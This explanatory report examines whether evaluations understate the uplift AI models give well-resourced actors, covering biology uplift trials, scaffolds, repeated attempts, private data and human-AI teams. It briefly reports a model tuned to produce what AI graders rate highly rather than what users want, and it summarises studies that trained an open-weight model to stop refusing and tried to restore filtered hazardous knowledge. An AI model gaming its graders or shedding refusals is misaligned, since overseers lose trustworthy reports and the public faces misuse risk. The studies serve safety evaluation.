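RAND's participants had colleagues, but their models refused many requests. OpenAI's biologists had an unrestricted model but worked alone, without tools, for only an afternoon. Active Site's participants had unrestricted models, plenty of time and a good laboratory, but they were novices who had to work alone. None of these trials tested a team of experts with unrestricted models, weeks of time and software built for the task.

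The Active Site trial was in some ways easier than real life. Its novices did not have to set up a laboratory, buy equipment or obtain materials without attracting attention. Any of these tasks might stop a lone attacker, but a state would find them much easier. However, the trial also restricted outside help by blocking email and messaging, and it told participants not to study the tasks at home.

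The trial bounds the average benefit to novices fairly well. Its upper limit of 2.62 means that, for these participants, models and tasks, a fivefold gain, which Vaccaro and colleagues gave as a worrying example, is very unlikely. The limit does not apply to a state, whose experts would start from a higher success rate but might also use the model better.

The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed gave several reasons why such results are hard to interpret. Some concern whether the model caused the difference between the groups, and Active Site handled most of these well. It blocked AI tools on the comparison group's devices, and only four of the 76 people in that group later reported using AI occasionally. Leaving them out did not change any conclusion. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

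Other problems are harder to remove. Participants know whether they have a chatbot, and their expectations of it may affect how hard they try. The treatment can also change during a long trial. One interviewee saw a model begin refusing more requests while the team was preparing a study, apparently after an unannounced update. Active Site openly added models as developers released them, including GPT-5 about two weeks before the end, so its trial measured the effect of a changing set of models.

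Participants' skill with AI makes the results especially hard to apply to a well-resourced actor. An interviewee at an AI company expected little uplift for someone who had never used AI tools, but thought they might succeed after six months of learning about them. Active Site gave participants four hours of training, whereas a state can hire people who have worked with language models for years. Another interviewee complained that researchers confuse how well people use AI today with how well they will use it a few years after a model's release. A trial measures how well people use it today, but a developer deciding whether to permanently release a model also needs to know how well people will use it later.

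The choice of task also limits the results. Active Site tested the laboratory skills separately, so nobody had to combine them into one continuous project. Much of an organisation's advantage over an individual may lie in running such a project, where people have to hand over results, keep track of failures and decide what to try next. The researchers caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate, or as an estimate of what people could do with extra software built on top of the models.

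The choice of comparison group can also hide a gradual rise in what AI contributes. If each year's trial compares a new model with the previous year's, and people do 1.3 times as well with the new one each time, then after three years they do about 2.2 times as well, even though no single result looks alarming. All four studies avoided this by giving the comparison group no AI. Gupta and colleagues did the same with their non-experts, who had at most two days to plan.

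Published trials may not be representative either. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees discussed 16 studies and did not expect three of them ever to be published, for commercial or security reasons. One interviewee said that companies' reports often omit whether participants had a day or a week. A government that had tested a model with its own weapons experts and classified data would have good reason to keep the result secret.

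No public trial has tested a well-equipped team of experts, and money does not fully explain why. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million Righetti gives for LAB-Bench, a leading biology benchmark. He thinks staff are the main constraint, because Active Site's trial took four people more than a year of concentrated work. A trial with teams of experts would be harder still, because experts are difficult to recruit and researchers would need a way to score a design that nobody has made before. It would also need closer oversight, since a team that succeeded might produce something dangerous.

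## How much do scaffolds, tools and computing budgets change the score?

Active Site's novices used chatbots much as any member of the public would. An organisation with engineers could have built software, called a scaffold, that let the same models run calculations, check the results and start again after a mistake. This is among the easiest of a large organisation's advantages to measure, because researchers can keep the model fixed and change only the scaffold or the amount of computing the model may use.

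### How a scaffold works

A language model receives text and produces text. On its own it can't open a file or run a program, and it retains nothing from one request to the next. A scaffold makes up for this by calling the model many times in a loop. The simplest one that ARC Evals, now METR, built for a study in March 2024 works roughly like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model the task and explains how to request an action.
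2. The model replies with a step of reasoning or with an action, such as a command to run.
3. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the text so far.
4. It sends all of this back to the model, which chooses the next step.
5. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or reaches its computing limit.

A model that answers only once when asked to repair a crashing program has to guess the cause from the code. In a loop, it can run the program, read the error message, plan and make a repair, and run the program again. If the program still crashes, the model can use the new error message in its next attempt.

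On a long task, the text eventually outgrows the context window, the amount a model can take in at once. A scaffold can delete the oldest text or replace it with a summary (compaction). It can also let the model keep notes in files. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built agents that play unfamiliar games this way. They test guesses about the rules with a few moves at a time and record which rules they have confirmed or ruled out. For a different set of puzzles, Frieder had several agents work separately and another agent inspect and revise their solutions.

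A capable model can also make its own tools. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes an example from September 2026. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, let the model run code while it played a maze game with guards. Astra wrote a program to solve the maze, then others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. A few years ago, an engineer would have had to write these programs.

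### What repeated attempts can buy

If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts therefore has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

This could make a test badly understate what a rich actor could do with a model. Suppose the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing some task, and each attempt costs $10 (both numbers are invented). An evaluator who pays for 100 attempts has a 99% chance of seeing only failures, and would then correctly report a success rate of zero. A state that spends $300,000 on 30,000 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success.

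But the state also has to find its few successes among roughly 30,000 attempts. That's easy if a computer can check each result, for example when the task is to write a program that passes a set of tests. If the state can't check the results, it can only pick one at random, and its chance of picking a correct one is still about 1 in 10,000.

Most real checks are imperfect. Suppose a check passes every correct answer but also a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the user stops at the first answer that passes. If each attempt has a chance p of being correct, the chance that the accepted answer is correct is p / (p + (1 − p)f). With p at 2% and f at 5%, it is 29%. The number of attempts does not appear in the formula, so the chance is the same for a user who can make a million attempts as for one who can make a thousand. With a better check that passes only 0.1% of wrong answers, it rises to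 95%.

A second AI model can check the first model's answers, but the first may learn to produce answers that pass the check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. A check that works well on mistakes that weren't shaped to pass it could let through many more wrong answers than its makers expect.

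Repeated attempts at a task aren't really independent. Two models might both succeed on 2% of single attempts. If the first has a 2% chance at every task, 100 attempts at each task raise its success rate to 87%. If the second reliably does one task in 50 and always fails the others, its success rate is still 2% after 100 attempts. A tester who tries each task only once can't tell the two models apart.

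Repeated attempts help more in software than in biology. A model can try thousands of faulty versions of a program at little cost, whereas checking a biological design may take weeks of laboratory work. In biology, the actors with the most laboratory capacity may therefore benefit most from repeated attempts, and a large computing budget would be of limited use without that capacity.

### What METR found in 2024

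ARC Evals tried to measure how much a model could gain from modest extra effort. It assembled 195 moderately easy tasks, such as fixing a faulty server, building a simple website and using the web to answer difficult questions. None of the tasks had been used to develop the agents.

Researchers first tested the raw version of GPT-4, which had not been trained to follow instructions. In a simple scaffold, it completed 5% of the tasks. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, completed 30%. The researchers then improved the scaffold in three stages. They first switched to OpenAI's own format for chats and tool use, then added tools for browsing, editing files and interpreting images. Finally, they had the model propose eight actions at each step and used a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, to choose the best one. With all three changes, the success rate was 38%,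 but the gain of eight percentage points was not statistically significant.

OpenAI's further training therefore helped about three times as much as the researchers' scaffolding. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most elaborate scaffold helped about as much as that training. *Frontier Lag* credits METR's 2024 work with showing that elicitation matters much more than the model version, but these figures don't support such a strong claim. The researchers themselves tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent.

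That conclusion counts against the view that states can easily get much more out of a released model. It would apply less to a thief who stole a raw model, since the thief could also try to reproduce the developer's further training.

The study may have missed some of the possible gain. The researchers could train GPT-4 further only through OpenAI's paid service, which allows fewer methods than having the model itself would. Each task also allowed only one submission, which ruled out some published methods that depend on submitting several answers and learning which are wrong. But the researchers had chosen tasks that agents of about this strength could sometimes do, which may have exaggerated the differences. Two publicly available scaffolds did noticeably worse than the researchers' simplest one with the same model, so a badly chosen scaffold can make a model look weaker than it is.

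A bigger computing budget would not have helped these agents. Each could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, at least ten times what an efficient solution should need, and success rates had levelled off by that limit. Newer models make better use of extra computing. Goemans and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful results. They report that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

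An earlier paper by Davidson and colleagues (2023), *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, instead expressed improvements of this kind as the increase in computing for the original training that would have produced the same result. Goemans and colleagues cite its finding that a specialised data set can be equivalent to a thousandfold increase. Performance improves slowly as training computing grows. If every tenfold increase cut a model's errors by 10%, for example, a thousandfold increase would cut them by only 27%.

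### The same model at 70% and at 100%

By 2026 the choice of scaffold could make a much larger difference. The clearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games whose rules and goals players must work out by experimenting. People can solve all of the games, and the score depends on how few actions a player needs compared with a typical human. When the test came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder.

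ARC Prize ran every model in the same plain scaffold to keep the comparison fair. In July, OpenAI staff investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol was doing so badly and published their findings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). They found that the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the record once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning that had led to those moves, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

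OpenAI changed two settings so that the scaffold kept the model's reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. With the new settings, it also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official scaffold.

OpenAI wants its models to score well, but ARC Prize has since found large gaps too. It now publishes results for both its standard scaffold and a "provider adapter", which uses the memory features a model's developer designed for it. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest pairs of scores.

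| Model | Standard scaffold | Kept reasoning or provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 (public games, run by OpenAI) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The scaffold can change which model looks stronger. With the standard scaffold, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. But ARC Prize's *Results* table, which gives one score for each model, lists 97.72% for Fable and 100% for GPT-6.2.

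ARC Prize also varied how much GPT-6 Astra reasoned before each move. The table shows the score and cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
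| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Raising reasoning effort from low to maximum added 45 points on the standard scaffold but less than one point with the adapter. More reasoning partly made up for the standard scaffold's poor memory, but even at maximum effort the model scored far lower than it did with the adapter's changed settings. Every run with the adapter also cost less than every run without it.

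These results show that a test can greatly understate what a model can do, but they are weak evidence that tests understate what states in particular can do with it. OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and in its coding agent Codex, so ordinary subscribers already have them. If a dangerous-capability evaluation used a scaffold with no memory, it would also underestimate the risk from amateurs.

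ARC-AGI-3 also suits scaffolds unusually well. Its games have fixed rules and clear goals, and every move has an immediate, reliable result. ARC Prize warns that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world. A good memory would probably help with a long weapons project too, but these games don't show whether it would help as much.

Readers often can't tell which settings produced a score. *Frontier Lag*, a study of academic papers that test AI models, found that only 21.2% of the full articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. Small shortcomings in the settings can also compound. If nine settings each preserve 90% of a model's performance, and they act independently, the model will show only 39% of what it could do. In practice, a strength in one setting can make up for a weakness in another, as extra reasoning partly did for GPT-6 Astra.

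### Does the model still set the limit?

A new model can raise the score more than a scaffold does. On ARC Prize's standard scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, a gain of 55 points. Giving Astra the adapter added 37 points. A scaffold can pass information to a model and give it more chances, but the model still has to be able to use them. If new models keep improving this fast, an organisation that spends a year perfecting a scaffold for an old model may do worse than an amateur using a new model.

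A scaffold may also contain the answer. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% in a game for which people had built a scaffold by hand, and 0% in an unfamiliar game. Much of the first score evidently came from the people who built the scaffold. A state has plenty of such people, but if they already understand the task well enough to build the scaffold, the model may not add much to what they can do.

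The evidence on the other side comes from weaker models. Frieder used an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and compressed it to run on a single graphics card. In nine hours, his system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. ARC Prize lists the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81%. The scaffold doesn't account for the whole gap, because the two scores come from different models and different games, and Frieder trained his model further for one of his submissions. He attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than to any single component.

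Strands Agents, which makes a free toolkit for building scaffolds, reports an even larger effect, saying its software raised Claude Opus 5's score from the official 30.16% to 99.95%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the two scores may not come from the same games.

Goemans and colleagues accept that most scaffolds add little. They think basic tools and prompts matter less as models improve, because a good model needs less help. But they expect complicated systems, in which a model works through many steps with a wide range of tools, to gain more from a better model. A strong model may be able to use all 50 tools it is given for a month-long project, where a weak model will get lost.

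If that's right, scaffolding and better models multiply each other's effects, and a state with the best of both would gain more than someone with only one. The argument is plausible, but Goemans and colleagues don't measure the effect, and the ARC-AGI-3 results can't show whether it exists. The adapter's advantage shrank from 37 points with GPT-6 Astra to 30 with GPT-6.2 Astra, but both models scored at or near 100% with the adapter, so any improvement in the score without it was almost bound to narrow the gap.

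### Which gains take money?

Scaffolds for well-known tasks spread quickly. Faisal reports that all the winning entries in ARC Prize's 2026 competitions are open source and can run offline. Anyone with suitable hardware can therefore copy them.

Building the first good scaffold for a task takes more work. Across the two competitions, 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries. Frieder's system needed a specially compressed model, changes to the software that ran it and a second, faster model to speed up its output. A state could reuse general features such as memory from public scaffolds, but there is no public competition to build scaffolds for designing weapons, so its own engineers would have to build the parts specific to that task. It would also have strong reasons to keep the result secret. Of the gains from scaffolding, this is probably the one available to the fewest actors, though models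 that write their own tools, as GPT-6 Astra did, will make it more widely available.

Making huge numbers of repeated attempts also favours the rich, but only where success is rare and easy to recognise. A large developer could also afford the 30,000 attempts in the earlier example, though not for every task in its safety tests. The cost falls as models improve. If a new model raised the chance of success per attempt from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, a 95% chance of success would take about 300 attempts and cost $3,000, which many amateurs could afford. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose in nine months from below 1% for the best models in the world to 75.56% on a single graphics card. A state that relies on computing power alone may therefore not keep its lead for long.

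## What do private data and specialist tools add?

A rival can copy a published scaffold or rent more computing power, but it can't easily get another organisation's unpublished experiments. A drug company may have 20 years of laboratory records, including thousands of unpublished failures. A government may hold classified test results, or a list of software flaws that the developers don't know about. None of the four biology trials gave participants this kind of data.

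### Three ways to give a model private data

The simplest way to give a model private data is to paste a document into the request or attach a file. This takes no engineering and works with almost any model. But the material has to fit in the model's context window, which can easily hold a 50-page report but not 20 years of laboratory records. Somebody also has to know which documents matter.

For a large archive, the organisation can build a search tool that the model uses while it works. The model might look up every experiment that used a certain enzyme, read the results and search again. The records must be digital and organised well enough for a search to find the right ones. Preparing old notebooks may take much longer than building the tool. The model also needs enough subject knowledge to search for the right things.

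The organisation can also train the model further on its data (fine-tuning), which changes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. This requires many examples, engineers who can run the training, and either the weights themselves or a training service from the developer. OpenAI's *accelerating life sciences research with retro biosciences* describes how OpenAI and the biotechnology company Retro Biosciences trained a small model, GPT-4b micro, on proteins together with information about their evolution and function. The training also let the model make good use of prompts of up to 64,000 tokens, so an organisation can gain by combining further training with data in the prompt.

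The need for secrecy limits which models a user can choose. When a model runs on its developer's computers, everything the user puts in its context goes to those computers, and a state hiding a weapons programme would be unlikely to send its files to a foreign company. It could instead run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines, but that model would usually be somewhat weaker.

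### Learning from earlier attempts

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes two tests that varied the resources available to a model. Anthropic ran them with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, using unpublished biological data, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

In one test, models received a set of RNA sequences, each with a laboratory-measured score, but were not told what the score measured. They had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score as high as possible. Each model made eight attempts, each limited to two hours and a million tokens. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people with strong backgrounds in machine learning and biology, who had up to three hours. Mythos 5's average prediction score was better than those of at least 90% of these people, and one of its attempts produced a better design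 than any of theirs.

Anthropic then gave each model reports on eight earlier attempts by Claude Mythos Preview, along with the scores for those attempts, much as an organisation gives a new employee the files from its previous projects. Mythos 5, Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 all improved on three of the four measures: the best design, the typical design, and predictions for the top 5% of sequences. Their predictions across all sequences barely improved or got worse. Anthropic suspects that the models concentrated on the best sequences at the expense of the others.

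However, the models also had 24 hours instead of two, and two million tokens instead of one million. Anthropic doesn't describe a run with the larger budget but without the reports, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the reports. Anthropic infers that Mythos 5 becomes more capable on long scientific tasks when it can learn from data on its first solutions. That's plausible, but the extra time might have produced some or all of the gain.

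The test also suggests that, in fields like this one, an organisation's ability to measure results may be worth more than its archive of old ones. An amateur could get a model to write eight reports for the price of the tokens, but couldn't find out how well the designs in them worked. Dyno, which had the laboratory measurements, provided the scores.

### When more data makes a model worse

The other test concerned a harmless virus that doctors use to carry gene therapies into cells. The models had to predict which of 1,000 altered versions of its protein shell, or capsid, would assemble correctly. Anthropic tried five conditions:

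- The model had only its own reasoning.
- It also had ESM-2, a specialised model trained on protein sequences.
- It had public data on shells from a different variety of the virus, and had to train its own specialised model on them.
- It had SwissProt, a general protein database, and had to do the same.
- It had both of these data sets.

Every condition had the same time and token budgets, so this test isolates the effect of the data much better than the RNA test does. The score was the chance that a model would rank a randomly chosen working shell above a randomly chosen failed one. A model that guessed would score 50%.

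Mythos 5 had the highest median score in all five conditions. When given the data on the other variety of the virus, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 did worse than they had with reasoning alone, and worse than ESM-2 did by itself. Mythos Preview's performance declined less, and Mythos 5's stayed about the same. Anthropic describes the data as potentially misleading and easy to overfit, meaning that a specialised model could learn patterns that hold for one variety but not another. It takes the result as a sign that Mythos 5 has better scientific judgement.

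The data made some models perform much worse, and the best model held steady but did not evidently improve. To measure the benefit of good data, Anthropic would have had to give the models results for the same variety of virus, which it did not do.

An organisation's archive probably contains many traps like this one, such as measurements made with outdated methods or results from a related project that don't apply. A model that can't recognise them may do worse with the archive than without it. The organisation's own scientists could warn the model about them, but someone who had stolen the archive would have no one to point them out.

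### What further training achieved

Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI researchers tried to make it as dangerous as they could, in the most direct public attempt to simulate a well-resourced attacker. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with skilled engineers, specialist data and millions of dollars of computing, but unable to train such a model from scratch. That is roughly the budget of an OC4 operation, the second-highest level on RAND's scale.

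Wallace and colleagues trained one version of the model for biology and another for hacking, using OpenAI's most effective methods. They also trained it not to refuse requests. The biology version's scores rose substantially on many tests, but most of the improvement came from no longer refusing and from using a web browser. It remained below OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and roughly equalled o3 on a set of tests from SecureBio. The researchers had built a data set to teach the model to find mistakes in laboratory instructions, the skill on which it was furthest behind human experts, but it still did not reach their level.

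Specialist data helped even less with hacking. The researchers trained the model on 264 practice challenges, and its gain on professional-level ones was within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, it solved nothing without hints. It mostly failed because it managed its time badly, misused tools and gave up too early, and more examples of hacking did little to fix these general weaknesses.

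OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached "High" capability in either area. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help with making known biological threats, so even this study of a sophisticated attacker used a threshold based on help to novices.

OpenAI's result is the best public evidence against the idea that a rich organisation can make a model much more capable by training it on specialist data. The company had an interest in finding the model safe to release, but it also used better training methods than almost any attacker could.

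The study's main weakness is its data, a collection that Wallace and colleagues describe as relatively small and incomplete. It included no real software flaws that were still unknown to the public, which an intelligence agency might have. The model tested is also old, and it was held back by managing its time and tools poorly. A 2026 model without those weaknesses might get more out of specialist data, or it might need the data less.

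### Can documents replace what a model never learned?

Wallace and colleagues also left out the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered from the model's training data. An organisation with such documents could try to put the knowledge back. One comparison suggests this might not achieve much. OpenAI had cut some of gpt-oss's biology data by about half, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not cut this way. But the remaining half may have been enough to teach gpt-oss most of the same facts.

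In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed far more. They filtered out documents related to biological threats, then trained several small language models from scratch on the remaining data. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The resulting models knew much less about the filtered subjects than models trained on unfiltered data, but about as much about everything else.

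The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge in two ways. First, they trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. The models resisted this training much better than models with other safeguards had. But each run took only about 17 hours on two processors, and a state could use far more computing power.

Supplying the documents directly worked much better. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper. When the filtered models could read the summary along with the question, they did well, as did the unfiltered one. Another safeguard made it harder for models to use the summaries, but none of the safeguards withstood supplied text combined with further training.

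An evaluator who tests a filtered model without documents would therefore underestimate what it can do for someone who has them. That means anyone who can search the web if the documents are public, but only the organisations that hold them if they are classified.

The experiment gives little evidence of how large that advantage is. O'Brien and colleagues designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had read the summary, so a correct answer shows that the model can read but not that it can do an expert's work. They also point out that a model adds little if its user could find and read the same document without it. The experiment didn't test cases where a model would add more, such as when an archive is too large for the staff to read or when the answer depends on combining hundreds of reports.

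### Specialist tools

Scientists already have AI models for narrow jobs, such as predicting a protein's shape. A general language model can plan a project and use these models as tools, and in some cases it can now do their job itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports a test of both approaches.

GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five medically important targets, using only reasoning and ordinary code. Specialised models then turned the shapes into sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and chose which candidates to make. Onava, a protein company, made 322 of them and found that 35 (10.9%) attached to their target, including at least one for each target. In a second experiment, models redesigned the parts of antibodies that attach to a target, and 128 of 182 new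 sequences worked.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), compares the 10.9% with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments. On a computer-scored test of designing a protein around a fixed piece of structure, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time and RFdiffusion 27.8%, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

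It's unclear how much the specialised models contributed to the laboratory result. To find out, OpenAI would have had to make and test a random sample of GPT-6.2's designs without the specialised screening. According to *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), on the Japanese site oaoage, OpenAI acknowledged other limits: attaching to a target is only one step towards a useful protein, and the models may have memorised parts of some of the computer-scored tests.

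These tools give a state less of an advantage than private data would. Anyone can download RFdiffusion and ESM-2, and general models are getting better at replacing or rebuilding such tools. In the capsid test, recent Claude models using reasoning alone beat a simple application of ESM-2. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found in 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools and at running protein-design projects. A laboratory that can make and test 322 proteins is much harder to copy than the tools, and a team without one can't tell which designs work.

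Developers test some specialised systems for danger. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for example, reports tests of a life-sciences model, including on capsid prediction. But a developer can't test a specialised system it doesn't know about, such as one built secretly on private data.

### Why there is no public number for restricted data

To measure what private data add to AI uplift, researchers would need four groups: people with and without the model, each with and without the data. Public trials have only the two groups without the data. The invented figures below illustrate why their results can't simply be applied to an organisation with a private archive.

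| What people can consult | Success without the model | Success with the model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public information only | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2.0 |
| An archive of useful clues, too large to read | 15% | 60% | 45 points | 4.0 |
| An archive that contains the answer | 80% | 85% | 5 points | 1.06 |

A public trial which found that a model doubles the success rate would greatly understate the uplift for an organisation with a huge archive of clues, and greatly overstate it for one that already has the answer. A drug company's records of failed experiments are probably more like the archive of clues. An intelligence agency's list of undisclosed software flaws is more like the answer, because the agency doesn't need a model to find flaws it already knows about. The data make both organisations more dangerous or more productive, but only part of that gain comes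 from AI.

Some evaluators use private data, but mostly to mark the answers. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, an OpenAI test built on 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that it will support a given hypothesis. The test doesn't show what the model could do with access to the rest of those laboratories' records. The capsid test also used private results only for marking. In the RNA test, the models received private data, but every model had it in every run, so the test can't show how much the data helped.

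The organisations with the most valuable data have little reason to fill this gap. Publishing a large gain would show rivals what to look for, and the details needed to make the result credible might reveal the data. Even a published result might not generalise. Goemans and colleagues note that restricted assets differ so much between holders that working with one government might reveal little about others. Evaluators would learn almost nothing about one agency's biological records from a test on another agency's software flaws.

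There is too little evidence to assume that the hidden gain is large. The thousandfold increase in training computing that Goemans and colleagues cite for specialised data comes from published research, not from a test of any classified archive. The few public experiments had mixed results. Supplied documents made up for missing knowledge on easy questions, but specialist training data did little for gpt-oss, and data on the wrong variety of virus made several Claude models worse.

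The uncertainty matters because a developer that considers only the most likely gain could overlook a small chance of a very large one. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that private data add nothing to a state's uplift and a 20% chance that they multiply it by five (again, invented figures). On average, private data would then multiply the uplift by 1.8, although the most likely outcome is no change. The developer would be right to plan for a fivefold increase, but it shouldn't report that evaluations understate a state's uplift by that much.

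## How much of a model's ability do its users draw out?

An organisation gains little from private data and good software if its staff ask a model the wrong questions or reject its correct answers. To find out how much users matter, researchers need three scores on the same task: people alone (H), the model alone (A) and people working with the model (P). Benchmarks measure A, while uplift trials usually compare P with H.

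*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes *augmentation* from *synergy*. Augmentation, or uplift, means that a person working with a model does better than the person does alone. Synergy means that the two together do better than either does alone.

If the model scores higher than the person, the pair gains (P − H) / (A − H) of the model's lead, where H, A and P are the scores of the person alone, the model alone and the pair. Suppose people score 20% alone, the model scores 80% and the pair scores 35%. A trial would measure an uplift of 15 points, which is only a quarter of the model's 60-point lead. People could have scored 80% by copying the model's answers. An evaluator who never tested the model alone couldn't tell this case from one where the model scores 35%.

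### Novices who did worse than their models

The trial by Zhang and colleagues, which Scale AI and SecureBio published in February 2026, measured all three. Ten people from fields such as English and psychology spent two months on written and multiple-choice biology questions, alternating between having language models and having only the internet. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, all able to program, did longer coding tasks, usually one each. The eight sets of tasks had time limits ranging from 90 minutes for a single question to 13 hours for a long virology problem. People with models could use several, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

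The trial's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4, from about 5% to just over 17%, which is still a large gain. Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets. The exception was the long virology problem, for which everyone received the key published paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models could add less because participants already had that paper.

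Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. On virology troubleshooting, novices with models scored 27.7%, against 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices without models. On molecular biology, experts scored higher, with 32.5% against 25.3%. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices could take up to 90 minutes on these sets. The experts also had no models, so the trial didn't measure how much an expert would gain from one.

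The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On molecular biology, the models scored 49.2%, nearly twice the novices' score, and on LAB-Bench they scored 60.5%, compared with the novices' 42.2%. But participants with several models didn't know which would score highest, so copying the best model's answers was harder than it looks in hindsight.

On questions about human pathogens, novices with models scored 41.3% and the average model scored 41.1%, so better users could have gained little more by copying the models' answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the novices scored 27.8% and the best model scored 21.1%. A few participants had found some of those questions online, which makes this result less reliable.

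Refusals probably don't explain much of the shortfall, since 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of trouble with safeguards. About 83% tried to check the models' answers, and about half were unsure which model to believe. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Checking helps only if the checker can tell right from wrong, and these novices often couldn't. When they said they were 100% confident, they averaged about 45%.

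### Where the right answers got lost

A larger trial shows more clearly where a model's knowledge is lost when people use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 British adults for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* and gave each one or two of ten written medical scenarios. Participants imagined they were the patient, listed the conditions they might have, and chose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three groups could each chat with a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

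| | Models alone | People with models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

The control group did about as well as the people who used the models at choosing a course of action, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. Using the models therefore made people worse at naming their condition, even though the models were almost always right when working alone.

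The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations. On average, accuracy therefore fell about 26 percentage points by the time the model made its suggestions, and at least another 34 between those suggestions and the person's final answer.

Part of the earlier loss occurred because users left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 users began with only some of the relevant facts. Just seven of those 16 mentioned further symptoms later. Some users asked closed questions, such as whether stress might be the cause, which narrowed the reply. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

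The later loss came mostly from people failing to recognise a right answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions people then listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. Misplaced trust also played a part. One person explained that the AI had seemed pretty confident.

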